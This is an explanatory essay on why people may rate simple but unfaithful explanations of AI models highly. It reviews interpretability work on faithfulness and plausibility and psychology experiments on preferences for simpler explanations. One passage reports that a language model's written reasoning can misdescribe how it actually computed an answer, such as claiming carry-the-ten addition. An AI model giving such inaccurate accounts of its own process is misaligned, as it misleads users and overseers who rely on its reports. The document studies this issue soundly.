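# Why people may rate simple but unfaithful explanations of AI models too highly, and which evaluations correct for it

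## What people judge when they judge an explanation of an AI model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows or can simply read them off the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that the company's developers do not understand how their own language model, Claude, does most of what it does. Interpretability researchers therefore build tools that turn some aspect of a network into something a person can read. This output is an explanation, and it usually takes one of three forms.

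A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it supposedly mattered to the output. Software often draws the scores as a heat map. If a program that sorts text by mood labels the sentence "I had a bad day" negative, the heat map might shade "bad" darkly and leave the other four words pale.

Labels describe the inside of the network instead. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are single units or combinations of units that seem to stand for one concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that is strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly inactive elsewhere. When researchers turn this unit up, it pushes the output toward blue things. The label for such a unit is the single word "blue".

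The third form is written reasoning, in which a language model explains its own answer in anything from a sentence to a page. The explanation can be clear but describe the wrong process. According to TechSpot's report on Anthropic's research, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part of the network works toward a rough total in the nineties while another handles the final digits. If Claude wrote that it added the ones and carried the ten, the explanation would be familiar and easy to check, but it would misdescribe that computation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) think such mismatches are likely in general, because a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced the answer and has no separate record of that process to consult.

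### Faithful and plausible

Most current work uses the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg object that researchers routinely measured one and reported the other, often without naming either. They worry that a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than with any other kind.

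*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a follow-up paper by the same pair (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), uses an invented film review to show that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A program classifies the review as negative because the word "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the output to positive. A heat map that highlights "disappointed" would satisfy almost anyone, even though it would be wrong about the program. Many readers would mistake the correct heat map, which highlights "Iran", for a bug in the tool.

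In the original version of the example, the program has two components, one that selects words and one that classifies the review from those words alone. The selector has learned to imitate highlights drawn by people. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but sends only "disappointed" to the classifier. By the criterion researchers used at the time, this highlight counts as faithful because the classifier received no other words. But it does not faithfully explain the whole program, because it omits the influence of "Iran".

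Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs that the pattern of highlighted positions carries hidden information in real select-then-classify systems. They trained a separate network to predict a system's decisions from that pattern alone, without the words. On film reviews, where chance is 50 percent, it predicted one system's decisions correctly about 69 percent of the time and another's about 54 percent. On news stories in four categories, where chance is 25 percent, it reached between 35 and 42 percent for three systems. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the classifiers used the pattern, but a person who reads only the highlighted words could not tell whether they did.

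An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being accurate but convincing nobody. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an extreme case, involving tools in which one network puts activations into words and a partner network reconstructs the activations from those words. The two networks could learn a private code of nonsense syllables that preserves the information perfectly but is useless to a human reader.

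Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should assess how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, instead of looking for single counterexamples. A short explanation therefore isn't necessarily bad, but judging it requires measuring how much accuracy was lost in shortening it.

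### Explanations that describe and explanations that persuade

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already considered this problem from the toolmaker's side. It treats an explanation as a small model that approximates a large one. The small model might be a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of branching questions. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the large model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that fidelity to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or patience. If the most faithful tree is forty questions deep and the toolmaker cuts it to ten so that people can follow it, that simplification counts as persuasion under this definition, even if nobody means to mislead.

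Herman warns about toolmakers using human reactions as the score to beat. Users trust and understand explanations that match what they already expect, so when their picture of the model is mistaken, user studies eventually reward tools for agreeing with the mistake. Publication amplifies the effect, because journals print the methods with the best scores and other researchers copy them. The field gradually fits its tools to shared human biases without knowing what those biases are. She calls this "implicit human cognitive bias".

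The paper reports no experiment, and its argument applies only if human traits predict which explanations score well. Still, in a survey nine years later, Barez and colleagues describe much the same situation. Researchers often demonstrate that their outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether they are faithful, which, according to the survey, "rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful".

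Herman proposed two remedies. One is to build the explanation in separate stages, first fitting the most faithful version and scoring it on fidelity alone, then simplifying it, so that the loss is visible. The other is to write the reader's leanings into the quantity that the toolmaker minimizes, as an explicit penalty:

C · Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

The sum is over inputs, and C, which ranges from 0 to 1, represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. A large C pulls the explanation toward what users already believe, by an amount anyone can see. Herman acknowledges the formula's weakness, which is that any human trait it omits still has a hidden effect.

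### Why researchers ask people at all

Researchers collect human reactions to explanations, despite the hazard, because explanations come without an answer key. Anyone can check whether a program has recognized a dog by looking at the photograph, but checking whether an explanation is faithful would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply. Researchers therefore use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and could reduce the measures only to 41 groups.

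A common proxy is erasure, in which researchers delete the words that a heat map marks as important and check whether the output changes. With large language models, the result can be hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is deleted, and that removing a comma can change an answer. If the output doesn't change, the heat map may be unfaithful, or the model may have fallen back on background knowledge once the text became strange.

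Researchers ask people to judge explanations because people are the intended readers. Jacovi and Goldberg object that this cannot work for faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. In their view, people's ratings measure plausibility. They also object to the popular shortcut of scoring a heat map by its overlap with the words that human annotators would mark, because that score measures agreement with how people would do the task.

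Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about heat maps on images. A sensible-looking map may come from a sound model and a sound tool, or from a flawed model and a bad tool that hides the flaw. A strange-looking map may mean that the tool failed, or that it worked and the model relies on strange evidence. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the map's appearance alone. A reader who dismisses the "Iran" heat map discards the only evidence that the film-review program is broken.

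### Evaluation with experts, with lay people and with nobody

Some ways of involving people in evaluations are better than others. The usual classification comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which was a reaction to a literature that relied heavily on the feeling that you know a good explanation when you see it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers score the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the tool with explanations written by people, which is a demanding baseline. Studies of this kind are slow and expensive.

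Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that laypeople can take part. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the one they find better. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. Participants give an opinion only in the forced choice; their answers in the simulation tasks can be checked against the model's behavior. Although Jacovi and Goldberg strongly object to ratings, they list forward simulation as one way to assess faithfulness.

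Functionally-grounded evaluation rates explanations with a formula instead of human participants. The formula typically rewards some property, such as having few rules or few nonzero scores. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation most appropriate once human studies had validated that property. But if participants in those studies liked short explanations merely because they were short, the formula will reward shortness too.

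Even the most realistic studies show only whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that produces heat maps by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when words were highlighted and distrusting it when punctuation was, even though none of the heat maps would reflect how the model reached its output.

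### Two things that "simple" can mean

An explanation is structurally simpler when it invokes fewer causes, and especially when it leaves fewer of them unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separate these two measures with medical examples. In one, a patient is tired and has lost his appetite. He might have insomnia and, independently, a loss of appetite, or depression might have caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite. The second explanation is more complex by the number of conditions it names, which is three rather than two. But it is simpler by the number it leaves unexplained, because only the depression has no stated cause, while the first explanation leaves both conditions unexplained. Psychologists have long studied the appeal of explanations with fewer causes, for instance in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007).

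For a heat map, a rough counterpart is how few words carry the weight. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, measure this with entropy:

S = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of the total weight that falls on word i. If one word has all the weight, S is 0. If two words share it equally, S is 1, and an even spread over the five words of "I had a bad day" gives about 2.3. Their two sample heat maps for that sentence score 0.96 and 0.44, and the map with the lower score is the simpler. Nothing in the formula refers to the model, so a heat map can earn a perfect score by concentrating on the wrong word.

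Ease of processing is how little mental effort it takes to read and apply an explanation, regardless of how many causes it contains. For example, the same scores for five words are easier to take in as shading than as a column of decimals. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow for this by distinguishing the number of units in an explanation from the form of those units. An expert may treat "neurological disorder" as a single unit, while someone else has to work through a list of diseases.

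An explanation with fewer causes tends to be quicker to read, so a rating alone cannot show which of the two properties people liked. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* argues that some of the apparent preference for fewer causes is really a preference for easy reading. The difference matters to people who design explanations. If readers dislike extra causes in themselves, a faithful explanation of a complicated model starts at a disadvantage that editing cannot remove, whereas better wording might be enough if they dislike the effort of reading.

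Suppose the film-review program comes with two explanations. One states that the review is negative because of the word "disappointed". The other states that "Iran" counted heavily against the review, that "disappointed" added little, and that the program would have classified the same sentence as positive if it had been about Hawaii. The first gives fewer causes and is easier to read, while the second is closer to what the program did. Do people give a higher rating to the simpler explanation or the more faithful one?

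## Experiments in which people choose the explanation with fewer causes

To measure how strongly people favor simple explanations, researchers need cases where the evidence supports a more complicated one by a known amount. Such cases are rare with neural networks, because nobody can say exactly what caused a given output. Psychologists instead invent diseases, so that they can set the frequencies and symptoms themselves.

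### One disease or two

The standard task comes from *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reported four experiments with university students. Each participant plays a doctor on the planet Zorg, where an alien named Treda has two symptoms, sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else causes either symptom. The participant picks the most satisfying explanation from a list that includes each disease alone and each pair of diseases. The main comparison is between Tritchet's syndrome alone and Morad's disease together with a Humel infection.

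The made-up words avoid a weakness of earlier work, in which participants could rely on what they knew about real illnesses. In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. But Lombrozo points out that the three conditions together are less likely than pregnancy, and participants also estimated them to be less likely. They may have chosen pregnancy because it was more likely, regardless of its simplicity.

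Experiment 1 had 48 participants. Among those who learned nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease. The other participants chose between two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92 percent of them picked the more common one. Of the people who chose one disease over two, 39 percent wrote that it was more probable, another 39 percent that it was enough to account for both symptoms, and only 17 percent mentioned simplicity. Probability is a good reason for the choice if all three diseases are equally rare, because an alien is then more likely to catch one than two, but the next experiment ruled out this justification.

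### A fourfold head start

In Experiment 2, Lombrozo told 144 new participants how many of 750 aliens had each disease (its base rate). The disease that caused both symptoms always affected 50 aliens. She varied the base rates of the other two diseases across eight versions of the problem, with 18 participants in each. Participants would have had to multiply those two base rates to work out how many aliens had both diseases.

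In one version, 268 aliens had one of these diseases and 280 had the other. If the diseases strike independently, then

P(one disease) = 50/750 ≈ 0.067

P(two diseases) = 268/750 × 280/750 ≈ 0.133

About 50 aliens have the single disease and about 100 have the pair, so the simple explanation is half as likely as the other. Treda's symptoms don't change this ratio, because the single disease and the pair are both certain to cause them. An ideal reasoner would therefore give the simple explanation a probability of 50/150, or one third. In the experiment, 67 percent of participants chose the simple explanation.

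Lombrozo models the gap as a head start. Participants behave as if the simple explanation were several times more probable than the complex one before they look at the base rates, and they then adjust for the base rates more or less correctly. She estimated the size of the head start by fitting a curve to all eight versions:

ln(odds of choosing one disease) = a + b · ln(P(one disease) / P(two diseases))

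An ideal reasoner has a = 0 and b = 1. A value of b below 1 would mean that participants gave the base rates too little weight, and a value of a above 0 would mean that they favored simplicity from the start. The fitted b was about 0.8, which was not significantly different from 1. The fitted a was about 1.3 in favor of the simple explanation. Since e^1.3 is 3.7, Lombrozo describes the bias as a factor of about 4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. Participants in effect started with a probability of 79 percent for the simple explanation instead of 50 percent. In the version above, the bias changes the odds of the simple explanation from 1:2 to 2:1 (4 × 1/2), which is a probability of two thirds.

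| Odds, one disease to two | Ideal reasoner | With a fourfold bias | Participants who chose one disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

Each version had 18 participants, so one person's answer changes the last column by almost six percentage points, and the bump between 2:3 and 1:2 is probably noise. In the bottom row, more than 600 of the 750 aliens had each of the other two diseases, and the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease, yet over a third of participants still found the single disease more satisfying. A fourfold bias alone predicts a smaller share, while the fitted curve, with b = 0.8, predicts 37 percent. Some neglect of the base rates may have added to the bias here.

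Across all eight versions, 71 percent of participants chose the simpler explanation. Poor arithmetic explains little of this, because 69 percent solved a problem on the next page that required the same kind of multiplication, and they were hardly more likely than the others to have chosen two diseases. The comparison with an ideal reasoner is also lenient, because its standard is that the share of people choosing an explanation should match the explanation's probability. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose two diseases every time that was the more probable explanation.

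### Distorted memories and plain numbers

People given numbers on paper may treat the task as a math problem. In Experiment 3, 108 students instead watched a series of screens showing aliens, 75 for each disease, with a sign such as a red dot on the forehead marking those that had it. Overall, 63 percent chose the simpler explanation, and 41 percent did so when the odds were ten to one against it. The initial preference for the simpler explanation was weaker than before, equivalent to giving it a starting probability of 68 percent.

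The students then estimated how common each disease was. The single disease had affected 5 of the 75 aliens, or about 7 percent, in every version. At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen it put its frequency at 19 percent on average, compared with 8 percent among those who had chosen the pair. At 1:10 the averages were 29 and 10 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant by itself. The two groups gave similar estimates for the other diseases, so the first group was not simply bad at estimating. Lombrozo concluded that choosing an improbable explanation had led students to overestimate how common its cause was. But every student estimated only after choosing, so a faulty memory could instead have guided the choice.

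Experiment 4 returned to the version with odds of 2:3, in which 61 percent had chosen the single disease. Lombrozo told some participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, so they didn't have to do the multiplication themselves. Only 17 percent of them chose the single disease. Other participants didn't get this count but had to pick the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46 percent of them still chose the single disease. In this second group, people who failed the multiplication problem were more likely to choose the single disease.

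Lombrozo suggests that people fall back on simplicity when they cannot see directly how probable each explanation is. This would also help to explain why participants in an earlier study by David Lagnado never preferred the simple explanation when it was less probable, since Lagnado told them the joint probabilities. His participants could also easily guess the point of the study, because they were 20 graduate students in computer science who each saw versions of the same problem with different probabilities.

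People who read explanations of AI models nearly always lack a joint count, like the participants who had none. For example, someone comparing two explanations of why the film-review program labeled a review negative has no table of how often each combination of words produces that label.

### Counting only the unexplained causes

In all these experiments, the explanation with fewer causes also left fewer causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo separated the number of causes from the number of unexplained causes by letting one alien disease cause another. In the structure they call the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes both symptoms. In the diamond, Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, and the symptoms appear only when an alien has those two diseases together. Aliens can also develop Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's.

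| Structure | Explanation | Causes | Unexplained causes | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hummel's led to Tritchet's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Tritchet's arose by itself | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | Hummel's led to Tritchet's and Morad's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Tritchet's and Morad's arose independently | 2 | 2 | 17% |

The 36 participants strongly preferred the three-cause explanation in the diamond, where it leaves only one cause unexplained. They split about evenly on the chain, where both explanations leave the same number of causes unexplained. People who wanted as few causes as possible would have chosen the second explanation in both structures.

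Earlier participants might have reasoned that two diseases are unlikely to occur together by chance. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo showed each new participant 120 aliens, with every alien's diseases marked, and varied how often the two diseases occurred together without Hummel's. In the chain, participants' choices followed these frequencies. In the diamond, participants behaved as if the explanation with one unexplained cause had a starting probability of 69 percent. Their choices departed from the frequencies only when the frequencies did not already favor that explanation.

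This result is slightly at odds with Lombrozo's fourth experiment, in which telling participants the joint count reduced the choice of the simple explanation to 17 percent. Participants in the diamond condition had also seen the joint frequencies, yet they still preferred the simple explanation. A plausible reason is that the aliens appeared ten at a time for 3.5 seconds, a pace chosen to discourage counting, so participants had only a rough impression of the frequencies.

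Pacer and Lombrozo also tested whether choosing an explanation distorts memory of the evidence. Some participants chose an explanation before estimating the frequencies, and others estimated first. When the evidence did not favor the single root cause, people who chose it misremembered the frequencies among the aliens as more favorable to it, and this distortion was larger if they had chosen before estimating. Committing to an explanation was therefore one cause of the distortion. A rater who picks an explanation before reviewing the evidence could make the same error.

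A last experiment varied how reliably Hummel's disease produced the other two diseases. In the strong version, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's had both; in the weak version, 18 of 39 did. The odds were 2:1 against the explanation with Hummel's in every version, but more participants chose it as the link got stronger. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value root causes because someone who knows about a strong one can predict several effects from it and prevent them all by treating it.

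Between 43 and 57 percent of recruits passed the reading checks in each experiment, so the results may describe careful readers better than hurried ones, although the main results held when Pacer and Lombrozo relaxed the checks. In the second experiment, 25 people said they had chosen an explanation for its simplicity, and 22 of them had picked the one with fewer causes in total. What people call simple is apparently different from what draws them to an explanation, so a survey that asks raters how "simple" an AI explanation is could miss the property that influences them.

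### Everyday explanations, where more causes can score better

People can also prefer explanations with more causes when the topic is not an alien disease. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) set out to reconcile the disease experiments with research on explanations that strangers write for one another on Reddit. In that research, 235 people each rated one of 24 explanations from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, on topics in history, public health, law and social policy. Explanations that readers found more complex were also rated higher in quality, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists then drew a causal diagram of each explanation and counted the root causes, which are the unexplained causes that Pacer and Lombrozo's participants had wanted to minimize. Explanations with more root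 causes also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.64.

A correlation across 24 texts by different writers is weak evidence, because someone who knows more causes may also write better. The same psychologists therefore ran a controlled experiment. For each of six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy, they prepared two explanations with different mechanisms and a third that joined the two. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the joined versions higher ratings on average. The joined version scored higher than the average of its two halves on all six questions, but clearly higher than the better half on only three.

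These raters do not seem to have asked whether the causes were real. One explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, when the death rate had risen slightly. The psychologists suggest that raters took the causes for granted and judged how fully they accounted for the outcome, so each added cause made the outcome look more inevitable. In Lombrozo's task an extra cause does not make the symptoms more inevitable, because a single disease already guarantees both.

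Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read short stories about events such as a university having a great year or a baseball team losing, with either one or three details. They rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 5.6 for the three-detail stories and 5.0 for the one-detail stories. In a later study, mixing good and bad news in a story had a similar effect when the number of details stayed the same.

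In their most direct test, 523 people rated how satisfied they were with explanations that earlier participants had written. Satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for each additional point of rated complexity when the story had three details, and by 0.24 when it had one. The larger increase for three-detail stories fits the idea that people want an explanation's complexity to match the story's. But people preferred more complex explanations even for the one-detail stories, so matching can explain only part of the preference.

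"Complexity" in this test also had little to do with the number of causes. The explanations typically gave one or two causes whatever the story, and the ones that seemed complex described those causes at greater length. In the set of explanations Lim and Oppenheimer drew from, rated complexity correlated 0.87 with the number of words and only 0.45 with the number of causes. Their participants may have been rewarding detail, so this result doesn't directly contradict the disease experiments. The joined explanations come closer to contradicting them because they did contain more causes.

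### Two rules of thumb that pull in opposite directions

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, try to account for both preferences at once. They start from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a simple explanation A and a complex explanation that combines B and C, the theorem gives

P(A | evidence) / P(B and C | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B and C)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B and C)]

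where the vertical bar means "given". The first ratio on the right compares how probable the two explanations are beforehand. The second compares how well they predict the evidence.

Suppose an airplane crashed either because the landing system failed or because the wings and the engine both failed. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the landing-system failure is 1,000 times as likely as the double failure. Now suppose that black smoke came from the engine before the crash. If a landing-system failure would lead to both smoke and a crash in only 1 in 10,000 cases, while the double failure always would, the odds in favor of the landing system become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10, so the double failure is now ten times as likely.

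People rarely know such numbers. Johnson and colleagues propose that people estimate both ratios from the number of causes, treating fewer causes as a sign that an explanation is probable beforehand and more causes as a sign that it fits the evidence. They call these two rules opponent heuristics. To test the proposal, they told participants about elves with two symptoms, which one disease or a pair of diseases could cause, but gave no frequencies. Participants answered on a scale from −5 (the single disease) to +5 (the pair). The average was −2.2 among those who judged which diseases a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have, and +1.4 among those who judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms.

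The account predicts a strong preference for simplicity in Lombrozo's task, where every disease always produces its symptoms and the second rule therefore has no effect. Johnson and colleagues found an average of −3.8 on the same scale when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and between −3.0 and −2.5 when they did so only some of the time. They chose the percentages so that both explanations predicted the symptoms about equally well. In one version, the single disease caused both symptoms 80 percent of the time, while the other two diseases each caused their own symptom 90 percent of the time and so together produced both symptoms 81 percent of the time.

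The preference for the single disease weakened and then leveled off as the gap between the numbers grew. Its average was almost the same when the numbers were 80 and 65 percent as when they were 70 and 50. If participants had just been drawn to the larger number, the preference should have kept weakening.

Subject matter also affected these judgments. For physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, participants thought the one-cause explanation more probable beforehand. For social systems such as volleyball teams, they did not, and they thought two causes fit the evidence better. Biological systems and artifacts fell in between. When 390 other participants judged which explanation was most likely overall, they favored one cause in every domain, but more strongly for physical systems (−2.8 when causes always worked) than for social ones (−1.8).

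Participants did not favor the complex explanation in any of these overall judgments, even for social systems, where the separate judgments about probability and fit suggested that they would. Johnson and colleagues suspect that printing exact percentages discouraged participants from using the second rule. For now, their theory better explains why a preference for simplicity shrinks than why it reverses. Lim and Oppenheimer tried to test whether the same trade-off explains complexity matching, but they describe the results as uninterpretable.

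Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity beyond probability*, argue that simplicity affects people's judgments in ways that go beyond estimating probability. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* instead raises the possibility that factors other than simplicity better explain the bias toward simple explanations.

### Which conditions produce which preference

Experiments that find a preference for complexity usually differ from the disease experiments in several ways at once, according to a short review in *Inside Ockham's Razor*. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore varied the causal structure within one experiment, in which 544 adults each read a simple and a complex explanation (*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*).

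The preference for one cause was strongest in the structure that Lombrozo had used, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. It was modest for a single effect that two causes could produce only together, as when a fire needs both a gas leak and a spark. People preferred two causes to one when each would have been enough alone, as when a plant dies after both a hard frost and a month without water. Stating equal probabilities for the two explanations weakened the preferences for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity.

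Causal structure partly reconciles the disease experiments with the Reddit research. An alien doctor chooses between rival diagnoses, and accepting a pair of diseases usually means rejecting the single disease. The joined explanations in the Reddit research, about China and other topics, didn't require that choice. Each half could stand as an answer, so the second half added to the first without replacing it, as with the frost and the drought.

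People are most likely to favor fewer causes when they choose between rival explanations of the same evidence and must judge for themselves how probable each one is. The preference is stronger for physical subjects than for social ones, and stronger when causes always produce their effects than when they do so only some of the time. It weakens when people are told how often the causes occur together. People tend to favor more causes when they rate an explanation they assume is true and each added cause makes the outcome seem more certain.

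Evaluations of AI explanations could meet either set of conditions. A study that asks people to choose between a heat map highlighting "disappointed" and one highlighting "Iran" resembles the alien task, because the maps are competing explanations and nobody tells participants the probabilities. A study that asks people to rate one paragraph of a model's written reasoning is closer to the Reddit research, and people might rate a padded paragraph with several plausible causes highly. Subject matter doesn't clearly show which conditions apply, because readers could think of a chatbot as a machine or as something more like a person. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, a study of medical apps, urges caution about relying on experiments with alien illnesses, which remove the background knowledge people normally bring to an explanation.

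## Ease of reading, coherence and the feeling of having understood

In Lombrozo's alien-diagnosis study, participants favored one disease over two by a factor of about four. They may have disliked the extra cause, but the explanation with one disease was also shorter and easier to hold in mind. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a recent preprint, separates the number of causes from ease of understanding. Participants sometimes overrated the probability of the simpler explanation, but this bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation in more accessible words, and also after participants had seen several similar scenarios. The number of causes stayed the same, so a dislike of extra causes cannot explain either result. Practice might also have taught participants how the probabilities work, so the change of wording is better evidence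 that reading effort matters.

The distinction matters for explanations of AI models because the people who build the tools are free to choose the wording and layout. If reading effort drives the ratings, a study meant to compare two tools may instead measure differences in their writing and graphic design. Participants could then rate a clumsy account of how "Iran" affected the film-review program below a smooth account of "disappointed". Researchers could reduce this risk with little effort by putting all the explanations in one format and letting participants practice before they rate anything.

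### Satisfying and probable are different questions

The preprint also disputes Lombrozo's model of the bias as a higher starting probability for the simple explanation. In its experiments, arithmetic mistakes skewed people's estimates of the starting probabilities toward the complex explanation.

This seems to contradict *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), which asked 233 American adults how likely a random alien was to have each disease or pair of diseases. The average answer was 33 percent for the single disease and 23 percent for the pair. But if each disease affected a third of the aliens independently, only 11 percent would have any given pair. Participants may have ranked the two explanations correctly and still overestimated the probability of the complex one, so both findings could be correct.

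The same participants judged how likely the symptoms would be if each explanation were true, giving 81 percent for the single disease and 66 percent for the pair. Johnson and colleagues had found the reverse, and their theory of two opposing rules of thumb depends on people thinking that more causes fit the evidence better. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both patterns and traced the difference partly to wording that affected whether the symptoms seemed independent. The second rule of thumb, that more causes fit the evidence better, therefore seems less general than the first.

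Participants also rated the explanations themselves on a 100-point scale, some for how probable they were and others for how satisfying. The simple explanation scored 36 points higher on average. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then adjusted for each person's own probability estimates to see how much of this advantage the estimates left unexplained. In a second study, they gave 233 new participants the estimates from the first study, so these participants did not have to make their own.

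| Rating | Advantage of the simple explanation when participants estimated the probabilities | Advantage when the researchers supplied them |
|---|---|---|
| How probable | 27.6 points | 13.3 points |
| How satisfying | 27.7 points | 23.7 points |

Supplying the numbers halved the advantage of simpler explanations in ratings of probability but did not significantly change ratings of satisfaction. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo conclude that people favour simplicity partly as a substitute for a difficult calculation and partly for reasons unrelated to probability, which might include ease of processing. In the second study, a ten-point increase in an explanation's starting probability raised its rated probability by about 5 points but its rated satisfaction by only about 2. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a weaker measure of how probable people think an explanation is than probability ratings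 are.

### Causes that are absent

The pair later proposed a mechanism that does not depend on reading effort. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, they suggest that people consider the causes an explanation includes and ignore the ones it rules out. One of their scenarios concerns antique clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. Each fault occurs independently in 80 percent of the clocks. Participants compared "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)" with "worn gears and a winding malfunction (not misplaced spring-plugs)". The probabilities are

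P(spring-plugs only) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

P(gears and winding only) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128

The explanation with two faults is four times as likely, because it requires only one common fault to be absent, while the single-fault explanation requires two to be absent. A person who ignores the words in parentheses compares 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and picks the single fault. If each fault occurs in only 20 percent of clocks, the single fault is more likely whether or not people count the absences, and four times as likely if they do. People who count the absences should therefore favor one fault when faults are rare and, just as strongly, two faults when faults are common.

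In the first study, 291 participants answered on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers meant a preference for the single cause. The average judgment of which explanation was more likely was 1.8 when causes were rare and 1.1 when they were common. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify the individual answers of 96 people who made this judgment. Of these, 43 percent favored the single cause every time, and only 14 percent switched as they should have.

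Participants might have assumed that faults are rare whatever the text told them, or they might have found the shorter explanation easier, so Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the absences harder to ignore in their second study. In it, 389 people read scenarios, including one about three factory machines that need oil. In one version, machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes mineral oil and C takes synthetic oil. Someone has used both oils, which refilling A would explain whether or not anyone had also refilled B and C. In the other version, A takes four ounces, B and C take two each, and exactly four ounces are gone. Refilling A explains the missing oil only if nobody refilled B or C.

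When the absences mattered in this way, the share of people who switched correctly rose from 16 to 34 percent, and the share who always favored one cause fell from 63 to 52 percent. Participants also wrote their own explanations before seeing any. Of these, 23 percent mentioned an absent cause when absences mattered, compared with only 4 percent when they didn't.

A third study, with 302 people, replaced machines that were on or off with machines in high-power or low-power mode. A machine in low-power mode now had an effect of its own, because it drew a little power.

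| Average preference for the "single cause" (positive) or the "pair" (negative) | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on or off | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| Machines in high-power or low-power mode | 2.2 | −1.9 |

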